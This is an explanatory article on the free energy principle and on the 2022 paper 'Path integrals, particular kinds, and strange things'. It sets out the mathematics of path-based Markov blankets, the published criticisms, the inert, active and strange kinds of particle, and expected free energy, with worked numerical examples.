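# Dalton Sakthivadivel and "Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things"

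## The free energy principle before October 2022

The free energy principle is the proposal that an observer can describe anything with a stable boundary, such as a cell or a brain, as inferring the causes of what affects it. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living things and then to all physical things. According to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), the number of papers published on it each year roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017, and again between 2017 and 2020.

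In October 2022, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa, Dalton Sakthivadivel, Conor Heins, Grigorios Pavliotis, Maxwell Ramstead and Thomas Parr restated the free energy principle in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. The paper describes a thing by the whole trajectories it is likely to take, whereas most work of the preceding decade had used the states it is likely to be in at a given moment. The reasons for the change lie in the older version and in critics' objections to it, and understanding both requires a few ideas from probability theory.

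### Noise, surprisal and belief

The mathematics starts from an equation named after the physicist Paul Langevin:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the list of numbers that describe a system at one moment, such as positions, concentrations or voltages. The flow, f(x), gives how fast and in what direction the system would move if nothing disturbed it. The term ω stands for random fluctuations, the small, fast influences that the model leaves out. The starting point would determine everything that follows if there were no fluctuations, but because of them two runs from the same start diverge, and one can only ask how probable each state or path is.

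Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of about 0.7, and a one-in-a-thousand event has a surprisal of about 6.9. States of high surprisal are unusual for a system. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) gives the example of a fish out of water. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might happen.

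Bayesian inference works backwards from an effect to its cause. Suppose a nutrient is present around a cell one time in five, and a receptor on the cell's surface responds nine times in ten when the nutrient is there and one time in ten when it is not. Before any response, the probability that the nutrient is there is 0.2 (the prior). After a response, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.69 (the posterior).

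With two possible causes the sum is easy. With very many it becomes impractical, and statisticians then start from an approximate belief q and improve it step by step. The quantity they reduce is the variational free energy:

F = D(q(η) ‖ p(η | s)) − ln p(s)

Here η is the hidden cause and s is the sensation. D measures how far the belief q is from the true posterior; it is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. The last term is the surprisal of the sensation, so F can never fall below surprisal. In the example, the receptor's response has a surprisal of about 1.35. A belief that gives the nutrient a probability of 0.5 has a free energy of about 1.43, and changing that probability to 0.69 lowers the free energy to the surprisal. F can be calculated without knowing the posterior, because an equivalent formula uses only q and a generative model, which is the joint probability of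 causes and sensations.

The free energy in this principle is a statistical quantity and, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) states, "not a physical free energy". Similarly, a "belief" is only a probability distribution. In *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues explicitly set aside the everyday sense of the word, in which a belief has a content that is true or false.

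### The boundary of a thing

To say that one thing infers another, one has to separate the two. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, make the inside of a thing statistically independent of the outside. This divides the system into four kinds of state. The division is called the particular partition, a pun on "particle", which is the word *Path integrals* uses for any thing. The paper illustrates the partition with a single-celled organism.

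| Kind of state | In the single cell | States on which its flow depends |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | The surroundings | External, sensory, active |
| Sensory (s) | The surface of the cell membrane | External, sensory, active |
| Active (a) | Actin filaments of the cytoskeleton, under the membrane | Sensory, active, internal |
| Internal (μ) | The interior of the cell | Sensory, active, internal |

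The external and internal states affect each other only through the blanket, which consists of the sensory and active states. (The caption to the paper's diagram of the cell mistakenly gives active states as the ones that external states influence; the equations and main text give sensory states.) The particle consists of all the states except the external ones. Its active and internal states are together called autonomous states because external states don't directly influence them.

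A blanket does not have to be a surface in space. In vision, for example, the position of an object is an external state, the light pattern on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state.

### The version built on states

Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* and his 2019 monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* also assume a non-equilibrium steady state. Among ten thousand copies of one system, each with its own noise, the distribution of states changes at first. At steady state the distribution stays the same, although every copy keeps moving. The steady state is non-equilibrium if the copies keep circulating in a preferred direction, so that a film of the motion would look different run backwards. Heartbeats and other biological rhythms are examples of such motion.

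The assumption is useful because a settled distribution gives every state a fixed surprisal, which can be treated like height in a landscape. The flow then splits into two parts. One runs downhill towards typical states and offsets the scattering from the noise. The other, the solenoidal flow, circles along the contour lines.

In his 2013 argument, Friston then wrote the flow of the internal and active states as a descent on surprisal. He asserted that the internal states parameterize a belief about external states for which the same flow is also a descent on free energy. Free energy and surprisal differ only by the distance between this belief and the posterior. He concluded that if both descriptions hold, this distance must vanish, and the internal states look as if they have solved a Bayesian inference problem.

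Later versions made this point with a synchronisation map. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and the map takes the internal one to the external one, so an observer who knew the map could read the external state from the internal one. Such a map exists if, for instance, different blanket states always have different most likely internal states. Da Costa (2024), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, sets out necessary and sufficient conditions for this reading. The steady state itself was still a premise, which Friston, Da Costa and Parr stipulated in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020).

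### The objections

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that Friston's 2013 argument defined the blanket in two ways, first by which flows depend on which states and later by independence in the steady-state distribution, and that neither definition implies the other. They also found a counterexample to the central lemma that holds even when both definitions are satisfied, but left open whether the lemma could be repaired. Ramstead and colleagues have since advised against citing the 2013 paper on this point and rely on a newer derivation.

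Aguilera and colleagues examined how often the conditions hold in the simplest systems that could qualify, linear stochastic equations with weak coupling between the parts. They found that the blanket and the required restrictions on solenoidal flow occur only in a very narrow range of parameters, and that those cases need a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. They also found that the argument confuses the average flow at a given blanket state, taken over many histories, with the rate at which the average state of one system changes, which depends on that system's own past. They compare the mistake to predicting what one animal will do next from the fact that its species, on average, maximises fitness.

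Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted these results. They traced the confusion of averages to unfortunate notation in a 2020 paper and denied that the principle needs it. They added that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described as doing so. Their reply answers the charge of error better than the objection that we can learn little from the principle about what a given system will do.

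The two sides draw opposite lessons from the same examples about how scarce Markov blankets are. Aguilera and colleagues expect blankets to be rarer in nonlinear systems than in linear ones, because the parts of nonlinear systems are more interdependent. Ramstead and colleagues regard small linear systems as edge cases. They cite Sakthivadivel's July 2022 proof that, for a broad class of sparsely coupled random systems, the probability of finding at least a weakened, approximate blanket tends to one as the number of variables grows. The theorem makes blankets plausible in large systems, but it doesn't show that any particular animal has one, because an organism is not a random draw from that class. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) raises the further difficulty that X-rays and gravity reach the neurons of a brain without passing through the senses.

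Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer objected to the free energy principle on biological grounds in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). As organisms develop and learn, they change both their laws of motion and which variables matter. A steady state is by definition the same at all times, so in their view it cannot describe an organism with a history.

Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors distinguished "Pearl blankets", a statistical tool for reasoning about a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the actual boundaries of organisms. They argued that the legitimacy of the statistical tool does not justify the claim about boundaries. Ramstead (2021) replied in *The empire strikes back* that both are the same mathematical object in two settings, and that a physicist may use it as a convenient fiction. Bruineberg's article drew 35 commentaries, which he and his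 co-authors answered in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022).

Moving from states to paths can answer only some of these criticisms. It removes the assumption of a steady state, which was the main target of Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer and a premise of the linear analysis. It still requires a Markov blanket, and Bruineberg's question applies equally to blankets between paths and between states.

### Sakthivadivel and the return to paths

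Sakthivadivel, then a mathematician at Stony Brook University in New York and a researcher at the company VERSES, joined the debate in 2022 with a series of papers, some written alone and some with Ramstead or Friston. The papers mainly dealt with the link between the free energy principle and maximum entropy, a rule that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 for choosing a probability distribution from incomplete information. Of all distributions that fit the known facts, one chooses the one with the highest entropy, since any other would assume something one does not know. If the known fact is the average of some quantity J, the rule gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−λJ), where λ is a constant, so the state's surprisal is λJ plus a constant. A constraint on what a thing does therefore also determines which of its states are surprising.

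In *Towards a geometry and analysis for Bayesian mechanics*, Sakthivadivel built a duality on this. Exchanging free energy for constrained entropy, and internal states for external ones, turns a description of the thing's beliefs about its surroundings into a description of an outside observer's beliefs about the thing. The duality ties the free energy principle, which is contested, to a principle of constrained entropy that physicists already use. The paper also contains the newer derivation of the inference result on which Ramstead and colleagues rely. The paper still assumed a steady state, because the duality concerned distributions over states.

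*On Bayesian Mechanics*, a review that Sakthivadivel wrote with Ramstead, Friston and five others and first posted in May 2022, gave paths a prominent place. Bayesian mechanics is their name for equations of motion written in terms of the beliefs that a system's internal states encode. The review sorts the literature by whether it deals with paths or with states, and notes that readers often overlook that the principle was "originally formulated in terms of paths". Friston had taken much of the mathematics from signal processing and from filters for brain-imaging data. That work used generalised coordinates, which list a state together with its velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives. The review dates the concentration on steady states to about 2012 to 2019, and attributes it to steady states being an interesting model of biological rhythms and to the derivations being easier.

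So the move to paths was partly a return to an earlier approach. The review also acknowledges a drawback. Because the path version assumes much less, it does not specify the form of a system's flow, whereas a steady state allows one to split the flow into its downhill and circling parts.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 23 October 2022, with revisions on 4 November 2022 and 13 June 2023. It was then published in volume 47 of *Physics of Life Reviews*, on pages 35 to 62. According to the acknowledgements, many of its questions came from a physics reading group that Ramstead helped to organise. At one point the paper cites Sakthivadivel's earlier work for the connection between free energy and maximum entropy. The contribution statement credits all seven authors with conception, design and writing, so it can't be used to attribute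 any particular result to him.

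## How the paper describes a thing by its path

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* starts from the same Langevin equation as the older version, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, but uses it to calculate the probability of each trajectory. These probabilities exist even if the system never reaches a steady state.

### Writing a path as a list of derivatives

A trajectory contains infinitely many points, so the paper needs a compact way to write one down. It uses generalised coordinates, the list of a state and its derivatives at one instant. These numbers give the coefficients of a Taylor series, the standard formula for rebuilding a smooth curve from its derivatives at a single point:

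x(t) = x(0) + x′(0) t + x″(0) t²/2 + x‴(0) t³/6 + …

A short list of derivatives approximates a path well only for a short time. For example, suppose a system without noise starts at 1 and has the flow f(x) = −x, so it decays towards zero. Its initial velocity is −1, its acceleration is 1 and its third derivative is −1. A Taylor series using the starting position and these three derivatives gives 0.604 after half a unit of time, close to the true value of 0.607. After three units it gives −2, while the true value is 0.05.

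Differentiating the Langevin equation again and again gives one equation for each entry in the list:

x′ = f(x) + ω

x″ = f′(x) x′ + ω′

x‴ = f′(x) x″ + f″(x) (x′)² + ω″

Here f′ and f″ are the slope and curvature of the flow. The paper drops the terms that contain f″ and higher derivatives, so its expansion is exact only for linear flows, as it acknowledges in a footnote. For example, if the flow is f(x) = 1 + x² and there is no noise, a system that starts at zero follows the curve tan t and reaches about 1.56 at t = 1. The three equations above give 1.33 with the f″ term and 1 without it.

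The paper also has to assume that the noise is smooth enough to have derivatives. White noise, the usual textbook idealisation, is not, because its values at any two moments are unrelated. Smooth noise is often more realistic. Gusts of wind and ocean waves, for example, are correlated from one moment to the next.

Five of the paper's seven authors and three colleagues later worked out this machinery more rigorously in *A theory of generalised coordinates for stochastic differential equations* (Da Costa, Da Costa and colleagues, 2024). They proved that an infinite list reproduces the path exactly over some interval, possibly a tiny one, if the flow and the noise are analytic, meaning that each matches its own Taylor series around every point. If the flow and the noise have only a limited number of derivatives, a finite list is accurate for short times, but lengthening it can make the fit worse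 over a fixed interval. They also say it is unclear what accuracy one can guarantee for nonlinear flows after dropping the f″ terms. The 2022 paper drops these terms, and the flows of living things are rarely linear.

### The surprisal of a path

Since the list stands for a path, the probability of the path is the probability of the list. Rearranging the equations above gives the fluctuations that any particular path would require. For the first entry this is the velocity minus the flow. Write X for the list, X′ for the same list moved up one place (velocity, acceleration and so on) and F(X) for the flow terms. If the fluctuations are Gaussian with a mean of zero, the surprisal of the path is

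L(X) = −ln p(X) = ½ W · Σ⁻¹ W + constant, where W = X′ − F(X)

The matrix Σ contains the variances and correlations of the fluctuations, so the formula measures the squared size of the required fluctuations against what is typical. L, which the paper calls the Lagrangian, is lowest when W is zero and the system follows its flow exactly. This path is the path of least action, and the starting state determines it completely.

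The names "Lagrangian" and "action" come from mechanics, where they refer to different quantities. Radomski and Dołęga (2024) explain in *Forced Friends* that the Lagrangian of classical mechanics is usually kinetic energy minus potential energy at a given moment, and the action is its integral over time. The action therefore belongs to a whole path. In generalised coordinates, the list of values at one instant already represents the path, so there is nothing to integrate and the two quantities are the same.

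The effect of noise is easier to see with white noise, for which the integral remains. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, used this form of the action:

A = (1/4Γ) ∫ (dx/dt − f)² dt + ½ ∫ (∇ · f) dt

Γ sets the strength of the noise. The second integral contains the divergence of the flow, the rate at which neighbouring trajectories spread apart. The 2022 paper's formula for smooth noise has no such term.

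For the earlier flow f(x) = −x, two paths that start at 1 and last one unit of time can have different actions. The first follows the flow down to 0.37. Its velocity always equals the flow, so the first integral is zero. The second stays at 1. Its velocity is 0 where the flow is −1, so the noise must supply a constant upward push of 1, and the first integral adds 1/(4Γ) to its action. The divergence is −1 everywhere, so it contributes the same amount to both actions and doesn't affect the difference between them.

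The first path is therefore more probable by a factor of e to the power 1/(4Γ). This factor is about 1.65 when Γ = 0.5, 148 when Γ = 0.05, and 5 × 10²¹ when Γ = 0.005. Strictly, these figures compare the chances of staying within a very narrow band around each path, because any single exact path has probability zero. As the noise vanishes, the probability concentrates around the path of least action. At Γ = 0.5, however, a typical run wanders well away from the most probable path. With smooth noise, the exact penalty depends on how smooth the noise is, but it is still inversely proportional to the variance.

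### A blanket between paths

The Markov blanket follows from the same formula. In the particular partition, external and internal states do not appear in each other's flows. If the noise acting on each of the four kinds of state is also independent, the surprisal of a path is a sum of four parts:

L = L₁(η, s, a) + L₂(η, s, a) + L₃(s, a, μ) + L₄(s, a, μ)

The parts measure the fluctuations that the external, sensory, active and internal paths require, in that order. Each part contains only the paths on which the flow in question depends, and none contains both η and μ. Turning surprisal back into probability turns the sum into a product, with one factor for the outside and the blanket and another for the inside and the blanket. Once the blanket's path, b = (s, a), is known, this gives

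p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

So the external and internal paths are independent given the path of the blanket. (The starting states must not already link inside and outside in some other way.)

The blanket's whole path matters here, not only its present state. Suppose two strangers have been talking on the telephone and the line has just gone quiet. Their thoughts are still related because of what they said earlier, even once we know the line is silent. But someone with a recording of the entire call would learn nothing more about one caller's thoughts by being told the other's. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, make the same point about physical systems. Once the blanket's path is known, it acts as a known driving force on two separate systems. They add that systems coupled in this way do not generally have a blanket in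 their steady-state distribution.

Describing a thing by its path closes the gap that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found between a blanket defined by flows and one defined by independence, because a suitable pattern of flows, with independent noise, now implies independence. It also avoids the narrow range of parameters that Aguilera and colleagues calculated for steady states. But an observer now has to know the blanket's history, while the older version required only its present state. The change only partly answers Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's objection. The system no longer has to settle into a steady state, but its flow and its division into four kinds of state are still fixed, and they think an organism's are not.

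### The variational free energy lemma

The paper then describes the internal path as an inference, much as the older version did with internal states. Each blanket path has a most likely internal path and a posterior over external paths. If different blanket paths always have different most likely internal paths (that is, if the mapping is injective), an observer can work back from the internal path to the blanket path, and from there to the posterior. The paper defines q, the belief that an internal path encodes, as this posterior.

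Let π be the path of the whole particle. Its variational free energy is

F(π) = D(q(η) ‖ p(η | b)) − ln p(π)

The first term, the distance between belief and posterior, is zero along the most likely internal paths, because the paper defines the two to be the same. Free energy then equals the surprisal of the particle's path. Given a sensory path, the most likely active and internal paths have the least surprisal and therefore the least free energy, so one can describe them as minimising it.

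The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition. In the earlier example of the nutrient and the receptor, improving a wrong belief reduced the free energy. In the lemma, the belief is correct from the start. An observer can use the lemma to interpret an internal path, but it does not explain how a particle might correct a mistaken belief.

Minimising free energy plays a larger role when q is restricted to a simple form, such as a bell curve, that may not match the posterior. Da Costa and colleagues derive such a method, called generalised filtering, which estimates the hidden causes of a series of measurements. They cite comparisons on brain-imaging data, radar tracking and the flight of a quadrotor drone. In these, it was at least as accurate as the extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool, when the noise was correlated over time. It was also ten to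 a hundred times faster than particle filters, which track many random guesses at once. These comparisons are good evidence that the mathematics is useful for analysing data, but they provide no evidence about whether a cell or a brain does anything similar.

The lemma also requires the mapping to be injective. This was a conjecture in an earlier version of the preprint, but it is a condition in the June 2023 revision, whose abstract matches that of the journal article.

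A small example shows how the condition can hold or fail. Suppose a system has no active states, and one sensor drives one internal variable according to dμ/dt = s − μ. The most likely internal path has no fluctuations, so an observer can recover the sensor's path from it exactly, as s = dμ/dt + μ. With a second sensor, the equation becomes dμ/dt = s₁ + s₂ − μ. An observer can then recover only the sum of the two sensors' paths, and many different blanket paths lead to the same internal path. The internal path no longer determines the posterior, unless the sum contains everything the sensors reveal about the outside. A system whose internal states are simpler than its boundary can easily fail in this way, so one would have to check the condition case by case.

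### The comparison with Hamilton's principle

The phrase "path of least action" brings to mind Hamilton's principle, the rule in classical mechanics that a system takes a path whose action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged. Radomski and Dołęga counted at least ten publications that link the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle, describing the relation as anything from similarity to equivalence. In 2008, for instance, Friston called his optimisation scheme "basically a restatement of Hamilton's principle of stationary action".

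They argue that the free energy principle cannot both be equivalent to Hamilton's principle and apply to organisms. Hamilton's principle, in their view, applies only to systems whose total energy stays constant, and organisms constantly exchange energy with their surroundings. Physicists can extend Hamilton's principle to some systems that lose energy by adding a friction term, but there is no general method for doing so.

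Their main biological case is Kuchling and colleagues' model of how tissues take shape. The model adds a friction term of this kind and averages over groups of cells. Radomski and Dołęga object that it has no rule for choosing the groups, so a modeller can keep redrawing them until least action holds. They conclude that the two principles are only formally analogous.

The decaying system above supports this conclusion. Its action contains no kinetic or potential energy, and the starting point alone fixes its path of least action, whereas the classical problem usually fixes both ends. The system also behaves differently in the two directions of time, whereas Hamilton's principle assumes that it behaves the same in both. Parr and colleagues show that reversing a path raises its surprisal by the heat that the system gives off on the forward path, divided by Γ. For the path from 1 down to 0.37,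 the increase is about 0.43/Γ, so with Γ = 0.05 the reversed path is about 5,700 times less probable than the forward one.

This does not affect the derivations in *Path integrals*, which concern probabilities and apply directly to systems that lose energy. But it means that the standing of Hamilton's principle in physics does not carry over to the free energy principle.

### Finding blankets that move

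Defining blankets through paths produces too many of them. Beck and Ramstead point out that at any moment every microscopic element of a system has a blanket, made up of the elements it interacts with. Requiring a blanket to keep the same components over time does not solve the problem. Any segment of a fuse would still count as a thing, whether or not it was alight, but the flame would not, because it moves along the fuse. Living cells raise the same difficulty as the flame, because they exchange matter with their surroundings.

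Beck and Ramstead look for the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system. They wrote an algorithm that labels each observed element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot pass from object to environment without first belonging to the boundary. A few hidden variables summarise each of the three groups, and those of the object and environment can influence each other only through those of the boundary. The algorithm adjusts the labels and the equations of motion together. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the best score. The score is variational free energy with the sign reversed, which is a lower bound on the log probability of the data.

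They tried the new algorithm on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and sends the last one outwards. An older method that assumes fixed blankets always picked out one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. In its second most common result, the still balls were the boundary between a moving ball on the left and another on the right.

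The second simulation modelled a burning fuse. After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary at its front and back, until the flame went out. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but they scored worse. The internal variable followed the release of heat and correlated little with the flame's position, which the environmental variable tracked.

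For the third test, Beck and Ramstead used the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system of three variables whose path loops around two centres. The algorithm labelled the path "object" near one centre and "environment" near the other, and placed the boundary at the crossings between them. The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell. The algorithm was allowed up to 11 objects and found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

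These results show that one can detect a moving blanket without drawing it in advance, which answers the complaint that flames cannot have one. The evidence is still limited, because all four systems were simulated and Beck and Ramstead judged the labels mainly by whether they matched human intuition. In the Lorenz case, the "object" is one phase of a single moving point, which few people would call a thing. Beck and Ramstead say that the labels have no special metaphysical significance, and that choosing among blankets requires a principle from outside the free energy principle.

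## The kinds of particle, from inert to strange

The variational free energy lemma needs only a blanket between paths and an injective mapping, so it applies to a very wide range of things. A thermometer might qualify as easily as an animal. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* therefore draws three distinctions between particles.

An active particle has active states, and an inert one has none. The random fluctuations in a particle's own states are appreciable if it is dissipative and vanishingly small if it is conservative. An ordinary particle's active states directly influence its internal states, but a strange particle's do not. Every strange particle is conservative, and every conservative particle is active.

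| Kind | What influences its active states | What influences its internal states | Noise on its own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | (It has none) | Sensory, internal | Allowed |
| Active and dissipative | Sensory, active, internal | Sensory, active, internal | Yes |
| Conservative and ordinary | Sensory, active, internal | Sensory, active, internal | Almost none |
| Strange | Sensory, active, internal | Sensory, internal | Almost none |

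### Inert particles

An inert particle's surroundings affect its internal states, but those states affect nothing outside it. A mercury thermometer is nearly inert, if one ignores the little heat it takes from the room.

One can model an inert particle as a Bayesian filter, which keeps a running estimate of something hidden and corrects it with each new measurement. Suppose the temperature of a room drifts at random and the thermometer's surface registers it with some error. The standard filter for this problem settles into moving its estimate towards the latest measurement at a rate proportional to the gap between them. The mercury follows the same rule, dμ/dt = k(s − μ), where k depends on how fast the glass conducts heat. For any value of k, some combination of drift and measurement error would make the mercury's height the best possible estimate of the room's temperature. Because such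 a combination always exists, the match does not show that the thermometer was doing anything beyond warming and cooling.

The authors say that we can never know whether an inert particle infers anything. This is because, as the table shows, two inert particles with the same surface but different interiors would have exactly the same effect on their surroundings. If an observer opened one up to look, its internal states would influence the outside, so it would no longer be inert.

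They use this to reject panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind of some kind. Their argument does block one route to panpsychism, which is to claim that a stone infers because the mathematics of inference fits it. But the argument concerns what we can know, so a panpsychist could agree that nobody can detect inference in a stone and still hold that the stone has a mind.

### Active particles, with and without noise

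An active particle can change what it senses. If it is also dissipative, like a bacterium that water molecules constantly jostle, the lemma describes only its most likely path.

A conservative particle keeps almost exactly to its path of least action, so we can describe its actual behaviour, and not just its most likely behaviour, as minimising free energy. Large things are the most likely to be conservative, because independent fluctuations tend to cancel, and the average of a million of them varies a thousand times less than a single one. The name is a little confusing, because here it refers to the near absence of noise, while in mechanics a conservative system is one that keeps its energy. An active particle whose states decayed to zero could be conservative in the paper's sense, though a physicist would call it dissipative.

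Conservative particles can be described as acting to cancel prediction error, the difference between what they sense and what their internal states predict. The paper compares this to a thermostat. Suppose the thermostat's setting amounts to a bell-curve prediction with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The surprisal of a reading is then a constant plus half the square of the error, where the error is measured in standard deviations. At 17 degrees, the error term is 4.5. The heating comes on, and when the room reaches 19 degrees the term is 0.5.

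An ordinary conservative particle needs no beliefs about its own actions. Its active states influence its internal states directly, and its free energy contains a belief about external states only.

### Expected free energy

The thermostat reacts to an error that is already there. Animals also do things whose benefit comes later, such as looking around a corner. To describe this kind of behaviour, the paper uses the expected free energy of an autonomous path α, the path of a particle's active and internal states:

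G(α) = expected cost − expected information gain

The cost is the average surprisal, −ln p(s), of the sensations that might follow. The information gain is the average distance between the beliefs about external states before and after those sensations. A path has a low expected free energy if it leads to typical sensations that also reveal a lot about external states.

The lemma about this quantity states that, for a conservative particle, G(α) equals the surprisal of the path itself, −ln p(α). The likeliest paths are then the ones with the least expected free energy. Two facts about noise explain the result:

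- If the active and internal states have no noise, the sensory path and the starting state determine α. The probability of the sensations is then the probability of α multiplied by the probability of the sensations given α. The expected cost is therefore −ln p(α) plus the entropy that the sensations still have once α is known.
- If the sensory states have no noise either, anything unpredictable about the sensations comes from the outside. The information gain is then equal to that same entropy.

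Subtracting the information gain leaves −ln p(α). These steps work without change for countable outcomes. For continuous paths, one also has to limit how finely one distinguishes them, because otherwise terms that should be zero diverge to minus infinity.

For example, suppose an external cue makes a particle look with probability 0.8, and otherwise it stays put. An object is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Looking shows the particle which side the object is on, and staying put gives a blank. The particle therefore sees the object on the left with probability 0.4, on the right with probability 0.4, and gets a blank with probability 0.2.

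Looking has a cost of −ln 0.4 = 0.916 whichever side the object is on. Its information gain is ln 2 = 0.693, because it reduces two equally likely possibilities to one. The expected free energy is the difference, 0.223, which equals −ln 0.8. Staying put has a cost of −ln 0.2 = 1.609 and no information gain, so its expected free energy is 1.609. Both values agree with the lemma.

The result holds only when there is no noise. If looking showed the wrong side one time in ten, the cost would still be 0.916, but the information gain would fall to 0.368, so the expected free energy would be 0.548, well above the surprisal of looking.

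The identity holds, but it doesn't explain why the particle looks. The expected free energies depend on the probabilities of the three sensations, which in turn depend on the particle looking 80 per cent of the time. If the cue had made it look 30 per cent of the time, looking would have had a higher expected free energy than staying put, and the lemma would still have held. Expected free energy can predict behaviour only if someone specifies the preferences independently.

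Modellers who use expected free energy to simulate behaviour usually assign each outcome a probability that measures how much the agent prefers it, and give each course of action a probability proportional to e to the power −G. Suppose the preferences in the example are 0.3 for each sight of the object and 0.4 for the blank. Looking now has a cost of 1.204 and staying put has a cost of 0.916, so on cost alone the particle should stay. Subtracting the information gain gives looking a G of 0.511, and the model predicts that the particle will look 60 per cent of the time. If an experimenter found that it looked 20 per cent of the time, the model would be wrong.

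The older justification for expected free energy did not depend on noise. Parr and Friston (2019) set it out in *Generalised free energy and active inference* as a *reductio ad absurdum*. A creature that minimises free energy acts to fulfil its prior beliefs. If it didn't believe that it would choose actions with low expected free energy, it would infer and pursue other actions, which would contradict the premise that it minimises free energy. The argument is weak where it moves from the present to the future, because free energy depends on sensations that have already arrived, and expected free energy on sensations that have not. A creature could keep its free energy low while ignoring its expected free energy. The 2022 lemma avoids this step, but it applies only to particles without noise, and it defines costs by how the particle behaves.

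### Strange particles and beliefs about action

In a strange particle, the active states don't directly influence the internal states, so anything the internal states encode about the particle's actions has to come through the senses. Animals are roughly like this. Muscles don't act on the brain directly, and the brain registers movement through receptors in the muscles, joints, skin and eyes.

The internal states of a strange particle are therefore related to its actions in the same way as to the outside world, and one can read them as encoding beliefs about both. The paper's example is a fish that believes food is delivered to its mouth. An onlooker would say that the fish swims to the food. Both accounts fit the same events, because swimming helps bring the fish and the food together.

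Since the belief now covers more, the free energy changes too. The paper uses a generalised free energy, which one can write in the same form as the earlier lemma:

F(s, μ) = D(q(η, a) ‖ p(η, a | s)) − ln p(s, μ)

The belief q is now about both external and active paths. In the earlier lemma, the active path was part of the particle's path π, so both active and internal paths could minimise free energy. Here the formula averages over the external and active paths. Given the sensory path, only the internal path can still vary, so only internal paths minimise generalised free energy.

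Expected free energy enters through the prior. Before any sensations arrive, the belief about an action is the probability p(a), which by the lemma equals e to the power −G(a). One can therefore describe a strange particle as expecting to do whatever has low expected free energy. This description has the same limitation as the looking example, because p(a) is still only the frequency of the action.

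Being strange is also in tension with being conservative. Without noise, the starting state and the complete sensory path determine what the particle does. In the exact limit, the particle is therefore certain about an action once it has received the sensations that determine it, and is uncertain only about future actions. If the particle in the example were strange, the probability it assigns to looking would be 0.8 before the cue and 1 after it. This makes the description more interesting for planning than for inferring what the particle has just done.

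Parr and Friston's earlier version of generalised free energy was explicitly about planning. They treated future outcomes as hidden states, like the unobserved causes of past sensations, and put preferences into the model as prior beliefs about those outcomes. This removes the need for a separate belief that one's actions will minimise free energy. It also makes beliefs about the future optimistic, because the preferences pull them towards preferred outcomes. For example, they suggest that nobody would shop for ingredients without believing that they would end up eating dinner. They found that beliefs about courses of action take the same form in this version as they do with expected free energy, although they are calculated from different quantities.

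The 2022 classification ends with strange particles, but *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (2024) extends it to particles in which some internal states are hidden from others.

### Handwriting and visual search

The paper illustrates these ideas with two simulations. In the first, an agent writes with movements generated by Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model populations that eat or compete with one another. The equations here have six competing quantities that take turns being dominant, and each stands for a location in front of the agent. *Predictions not commands* describes the agent as having a prior belief that an invisible moving target will draw its finger along.

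The belief yields predictions about what the agent should feel in its joints if the finger were moving that way. At first the sensations don't match, so the agent exerts forces on its joints to cancel the error, and the finger moves as predicted. Plotted against a steadily moving background, the finger's path looks like a row of joined letters, which *The phantastic organ* likens to "j" and "a". The model contains no command to write. As with the fish, the agent believes that something will happen to it, and its movement makes the belief true.

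The simulation dates from 2011, as a model of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same. In a second run, the agent had only visual sensations, as if it were watching someone else write. The same six quantities that had driven its own writing now tracked the writing it observed.

In the second simulation, an agent looks at a picture of an upright face. Its three hypotheses are that the face is upright, upside down or rotated. It sees only a small part of the picture at a time, and chooses where to look next by calculating the expected free energy of each possible eye movement. Between eye movements, the agent updates its beliefs over 16 steps of 12 milliseconds each, or about a fifth of a second. The run ends after eight eye movements.

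The places worth looking at change as the agent inspects the scene. A spot it has just inspected loses its value because a second look would reveal little that is new, and the agent grows more confident about what it is seeing. This simulation comes from *Perceptions as Hypotheses* (Friston, Adams and colleagues, 2012), which treats eye movements as experiments that test beliefs about a scene and describes the simulated sequences as reminiscent of real eye movements. The same simulation appears in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020).

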